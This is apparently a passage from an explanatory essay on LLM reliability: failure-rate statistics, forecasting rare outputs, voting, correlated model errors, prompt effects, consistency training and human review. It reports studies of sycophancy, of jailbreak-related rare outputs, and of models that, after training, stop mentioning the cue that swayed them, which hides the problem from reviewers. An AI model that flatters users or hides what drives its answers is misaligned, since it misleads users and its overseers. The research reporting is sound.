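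A tester who knows the real mix of requests can reweight the results. In a 3,000-question test, the model might fail 6 of the 30 requests of the troublesome kind, and multiplying that 20% by 0.3, their share of actual use, recovers the 6%. But with only 30 such requests, their true failure rate could be between about 8% and 39%, so the overall rate in actual use could be between 2% and 12%. It would be better to include more of these requests in the test.

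*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the software engineering term "operational profile" for the requests a system will receive and how often each occurs. The same model might suit a bookshop but not a tyre shop, so a reliability claim has to state whose use it covers.

Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will see failures. Tests that look for faults should use hard and suspicious cases, as Wu and colleagues did for SaliTrap. But counting faults is a poor way to estimate how often they will cause failures. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent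 ten in the same period.

### The average and the worst variant

A test with the right mix of requests gives a good estimate of the average failure rate, but a model may still fail almost every time on a particular input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on templates for grade-school math problems, with about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. There are 24 blue golf balls, but GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort answered 12. About 82% of its failures on that template involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from many runs, so these errors were repeatable.

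The average is the right measure when inputs vary from one use to the next and the losses add up, as when staff correct an occasional misfiled email. The worst variant matters more to someone who has to use it repeatedly. For example, if a model mishandles the fraction 2/7, an accountant whose client owns 2/7 of a business would run into the same error every month. The worst variant also matters when an attacker can search for wording that causes a failure, or when a single failure would be a disaster.

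Kim and colleagues use the clustering to reduce the number of test runs needed. Their method oversamples values that have caused failures, then gives those results less weight. If a value appears in 5% of ordinary problems but 50% of test problems, each of its failures counts as 0.05/0.5, or a tenth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than sampling evenly for the same precision. It also revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

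The method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few. It also works by provoking failures, which is harmless in arithmetic, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some critical aircraft systems must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a tester can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure and no other knowledge. They put the chance of surviving another t hours at

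t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a tester who wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a billion hours without failure has to run it for a billion hours first.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be about 114 years.

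Language models are easier to test in bulk, because a company can run thousands of copies and a question takes seconds or minutes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate of one in a billion. At one cent per run, that would cost $30 million. The tester also has to judge the answers. An automatic judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 would raise three million false alarms, and one that cannot detect certain errors would miss them however long the test ran. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computing had made longer tests possible, so the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the judging. They also wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, since what a tester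 can show depends on the system and the budget.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered four other kinds of evidence for such a claim: the record of similar products, calculations from the reliability of a system's parts, mathematical proof, and small changes to a design that had already proved reliable. They found all four useful but insufficient. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. A proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the system in use. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't show which way of building such software is best at these failure rates, so engineers must rely on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

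Most of this evidence is harder to get for a language model than for conventional software, because a good answer to an open-ended request is difficult to describe formally. But engineers can get it for the ordinary programs around the model, such as one that blocks deletions. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines program analysis with testing. If the analysis proves that a program handles 99.9% of its inputs correctly, testing only has to cover the other 0.1%, which reduces the number of test runs needed from three billion to three million.

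### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. Two queries may both produce acceptable answers in the test, but one might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer and the other 1 in a million.

Let p be the probability of a bad answer that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of −ln p often falls along a straight line as the logarithm of n rises. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

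| Queries (n) | −ln p | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

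Over that wider range, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact piece of text, which is usually tiny. In a smaller experiment that counted useful instructions in repeated answers, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that the line continues beyond the data. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, while a popular product may handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also didn't test reasoning errors. Those may be harder to forecast, since GPT-4 went from almost always right to almost always wrong between versions of the Alice question, with few intermediate results to extrapolate from.

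*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a similar approach, but its 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The researchers randomly assigned each query to the test or the simulated deployment, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both. Failures on new requests would be harder to forecast.

### What a change does to old evidence

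A test result applies to the system tested, including its model version, prompt, tools and settings. If any of these changes, the old trials alone no longer support the same bound on the failure rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100 correct answers to the car wash question support a failure rate below 3%, but only with the short prompt used in those runs. The model failed most of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt.

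A new tool can cause failures that earlier tests could not have revealed. If an agent could only read a database during testing, it could not have deleted it in any number of trials. Users can also change while the software stays the same. A shop that starts selling tyres will get more of the questions its model handles badly.

Earlier results still help a tester decide where to look for failures. Running the same questions on the old and new versions shows which answers changed, and 300 fresh questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%. But to claim again that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 new trials without a failure, unless there is a good reason to think the change was harmless. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about repairs, which can introduce new faults. A developer who rewrites a prompt until the model passes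 the questions it had failed also needs new questions to find out whether the repair works more widely.

### How low does the failure rate need to be?

That depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can stop or undo it. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 refund decisions a month, and the company will accept one uncorrected mistake a month. If c is the share of mistakes that staff catch or reverse, the highest acceptable failure rate is

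f = 1 / (10,000 × (1 − c))

With no review, f is 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show. If staff catch 90% of mistakes, f rises to 0.1% and 3,000 trials are enough. If they can also reverse half of the remaining mistakes without harm, f is 0.2% and 1,500 are enough.

A single limit for all mistakes may be too crude. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes separate limits for errors such as a wrong amount, account number or currency. The process owner sets the limits, and the system handles documents automatically only if the upper bound on the rate of each error is within its limit. With seven types of error and a 95% confidence bound for each, the chance that at least one true error rate exceeds its bound could be as high as 35%, so each bound needs a higher confidence level.

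When a failure is severe and permanent, the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any practical test to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers can never assume that a safety-critical program fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers add separate safety mechanisms.

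Human review also needs testing, because people tend to follow incorrect automated advice. The company could plant realistic mistakes among the refund decisions and count how many its staff catch. If they caught all 30 out of 30, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10%, which is just enough to support the 90% catch rate in the refund example.

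## What makes a system built on an inconsistent model more dependable?

If staff correct nine out of ten of the model's mistakes, a refund system makes a tenth as many errors as the model alone. Developers can also ask the model several times and use the most common answer, rewrite its instructions, check its output with ordinary software, or train it to answer more consistently. Each remedy fails under particular conditions, and some can make results worse.

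### Taking a vote

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs. If three runs are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now suppose the model is right in only 40% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in all the others:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The vote has lowered the system's accuracy, and adding more runs lowers it further. With 15 runs, the majority is right only 21% of the time. The vote also makes the system look more consistent. Two single runs of this model agree 52% of the time, while two 15-run votes agree 66% of the time, usually on the wrong answer.

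Voting can help even a model that is right only 40% of the time, if its errors are spread across different wrong answers. If it gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer is still the most common, and a large enough vote will pick it. GPT-4.1-mini completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi this way because the right move won the vote at every step. Voting couldn't have helped GPT-4 on the version of the Alice question that it almost always got wrong.

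Voting across different wordings might change which answer is most common. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions left models' average accuracy fairly stable but changed many individual answers. It reports that models can recover some of the lost answers by rewording a question themselves and combining the results. A paraphrase of the Alice question could mention the brothers first but would have to keep the same numbers, so it would help only if the order was misleading GPT-4. A fair test would compare five rewordings with five repeats of the original, since extra runs alone can improve the result.

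### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Another option is to poll several models, hoping they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. On the first, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

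Accurate models often agree by chance because they are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this in 130 models and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The more accurate models still made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers.

Some of these shared mistakes probably come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to a flawed test. The 160 questions and the 42% figure both come from MMLU-Pro, so faulty questions may have raised that figure somewhat.

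Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure.

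Majority voting would help someone who didn't know which of the 15 models was best. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat all but four of them, so the researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. But 15 independent models with that average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 points.

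They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. But if 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors also weaken a system in which one model checks another. A model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

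### Better instructions for the car wash question

Instructions can change a model's most common answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tried six sets of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs of the car wash question for each:

| Instructions | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
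| Adviser role, plus four reasoning steps | 17 |
| Adviser role, facts and steps | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The four steps were to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. They helped much more than the facts did, even though the facts included where the car was parked, which nearly reveals the answer. In all 17 correct runs with the steps and no facts, the model described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Writing down the right goal may have led the model to the right answer, or something earlier in the run may have led to both.

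When a run failed, the researchers asked the model, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without the four steps, the model corrected itself in at least 95% of cases. With them, it corrected two of three failures, and with the added facts it failed once and didn't correct itself. The study suggests that a structured argument makes a wrong answer harder to correct, but four cases are too few to tell. The follow-up question is also a strong hint, and a user who could ask it wouldn't need the model's help.

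In the follow-up study *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers with a short prompt that contained the same four steps. When those steps were inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, none of 20 answers were correct with one user's profile, and six of 20 were correct with another's.

Heejin Jo, who wrote both studies, blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model began one response with "Short answer: Walk", then reasoned that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

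This explanation is plausible but untested, because Jo didn't move or remove individual instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either instruction could have hurt performance. The follow-up study didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so the newer model might have answered correctly anyway. Both studies cover one question and one family of models, and the follow-up had extended thinking turned off. Still, they give developers a good reason to test an instruction inside the full prompt they plan to use.

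### Checking the answer with other software

Ordinary software can catch mistakes that several models share, because it doesn't produce answers the way they do. A system can run code to do a calculation, use a formal solver to find what follows from a set of rules, or use a proof checker to verify every step of a proof. A database constraint can reject a forbidden change, such as a refund larger than the fare, but it would still allow a refund of the right size to the wrong customer.

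All of these tools require a person or a model to first write a formal version of the problem. If a model translates "Alice has four sisters and one brother" into a program that sets the brother's sisters to four, the program will run without errors and print the wrong answer. Code would also have reproduced Gemini's wrong figure for small-boat arrivals, because the subtraction itself was correct.

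A mistranslation can be hard to spot. Suppose an airline promises a refund "if the flight is cancelled or delayed by three hours and the passenger has not accepted another flight". A model could translate this in two ways:

(cancelled or delayed) and not rebooked

cancelled or (delayed and not rebooked)

A passenger whose flight was cancelled and who accepted another flight gets no refund under the first rule but gets one under the second. A solver will apply either rule without error, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof from either, but neither tool can determine which rule the airline intended.

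The disputed "all" and "some" questions raise the same problem, since someone has to tell the solver whether "all" implies "some". A solver also won't add a condition that nobody wrote down, such as the need to bring the car to the car wash.

Developers can reduce this risk by having an expert approve each rule once, before the system applies it to thousands of cases, and by testing the rule on cases with known answers. Models can write these test cases, but a person should check them too, since even GPT-5 sometimes wrote invalid ones.

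A simple check can catch only some incorrect legal citations. Manrique and colleagues also asked the models to write answers about Colombian law and cite the rules that supported them. Only about half the citations were correct. The rest named either a rule that doesn't exist or a real one that didn't apply to the question. A program with a complete database of laws could reject every invented rule, but it would accept the real ones that didn't apply.

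### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also try to make the model itself more consistent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They added a cue to questions, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong. They then trained the model to give the same response it had given without the cue. A second method instead trained the model's internal activations to match those it produced without the cue.

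The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller Gemma models, without lowering accuracy on plain questions. The tests used new questions but the same kind of cue. Irpan and colleagues caution that the method assumes the model behaves well without the cue. If it doesn't, the training can make it consistently wrong. The smaller BERT model is evidence of this risk, since it became more consistent but much less accurate.

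Evidence is mixed on whether training against one kind of cue also helps with others. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced the first method, reports that training on one kind of cue reduced the effect of eight others. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Imran, Gupta and colleagues trained two open-weight models to resist arguments for a wrong answer and tested them on five other cues. The standard method helped Llama 3.1 8B on average but not GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to be swayed by the one cue that involved a longer conversation.

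As a side effect, when a cue still changed the trained model's answer, the model was less likely to mention the cue in its response, which would make the problem harder for a reviewer to notice.

Imran and colleagues therefore tried to match only how often the model follows a cue, leaving it free to write what it likes. Suppose it picks the suggested answer in 40% of runs with the cue and 5% without. If T is 1 for a response that picks the suggested answer and 0 for any other, the reward is

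−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

This gives a reward of −0.21 for picking the suggested answer and +0.14 for not picking it. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates get closer. This method reduced the average effect of the untrained cues in both models and mostly did not make them less likely to mention the cue. It needed only 64 training questions but used much more computing power, because the researchers had to sample 128 responses to each version of every question.

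All these cues push the model toward a particular answer. A model that learns to resist them may do better when users object to a correct answer, but that doesn't show it will handle contraposition or new numbers better. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on reworded questions made small models about as consistent across paraphrases as much larger ones. Ariyani and colleagues had less success training their model on logic puzzles with reordered premises.

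### Declining to answer

A system can be set to answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold and to send all other questions to a person. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its confidence is above the threshold on 70 of them, and it gets 68 of those right. If the system answers only those 70, its error rate falls from 20% to about 3%, but a person has to handle the other 30, including 12 that the model would have got right.

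If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the error rate would still be 20%, or about 14 of the 70 answers. GPT-5.5 falls somewhere between these cases, judging by its confidence ratings on the customer-service tasks.

Checking whether repeated runs agree, instead of relying on a model's stated confidence, can catch only errors that vary between runs. In Opper's car wash test, 33 models failed every repeat, so a rule that accepted unanimous answers would have accepted their wrong answers.

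An answer's relevance to the question is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. In the Colombian test, models whose written answers were more on topic tended to be less correct (correlation −0.46). With only 15 models, that correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no support for trusting an answer because it sounds relevant.

Common scoring rules may also discourage models from admitting that they don't know. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that benchmarks which treat uncertainty as a wrong answer reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right gains by answering only if

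p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A wrong answer must then lose 9 points for answering to be worthwhile only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being correct. Even then, the model has to be able to estimate that chance.

### Asking a person to check

A reviewer has to look for mistakes and be able to recognise them. Manrique and colleagues cite incidents in several countries where lawyers and judges pasted AI-written text into briefs and rulings without verifying it, although they were qualified to do so. Some of the text referred to laws and cases that don't exist.

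Careful reviewers also miss errors. A legal assistant, a specialist and a committee reviewed the questions in the Colombian benchmark, and 93% of the questions were edited at least once. One question still had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers found the error when they examined the hardest questions, and 14 of the 15 models had answered that one incorrectly. A company could direct its reviewers the same way, by having a person check any official answer that nearly every model disagrees with.

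Reviewers do better with a specific task. A lawyer who has to open each cited article and mark the sentence that supports the answer will probably catch more bad citations than one who only judges whether the answer looks right. Checking this way takes longer, and it still depends on the lawyer knowing which law applies.

Adding a human reviewer to an automatic check may also help less than expected. If each independently catches 60% of mistakes, together they catch 84%. But if both catch the same obvious 60% and miss the subtle 40%, the reviewer adds nothing. A company that tests its reviewers with planted mistakes should therefore include some that its software is known to miss.

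### Which remedy suits which failure?

Before paying for a remedy, a developer should repeat a failed question about ten times without changes, then try it in several wordings. The results help show which kind of failure it is:

| Failure | What may help | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | A software check, or a reviewer who knows the subject | The formal version contains the same mistake, or the reviewer doesn't notice |
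| A different answer after rewording | A vote across wordings, or training on that kind of change | The most common answer is wrong |
| Contradictory answers to linked questions | More reasoning effort, or a program that compares the answers and sends conflicts to a person | Both answers are wrong but compatible |
| A different outcome when the question is repeated | A vote across repeats | The most common answer is wrong |

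A company can remove some of the variation without changing the model. A form with fixed fields for the flight number and the reason for a refund reduces differences in how customers word their requests. Saving an answer and giving it to everyone who asks the same question removes differences between runs. But if the saved answer is wrong, everyone who asks that question will get it, so someone should check the answer before it is saved and whenever the policy changes.
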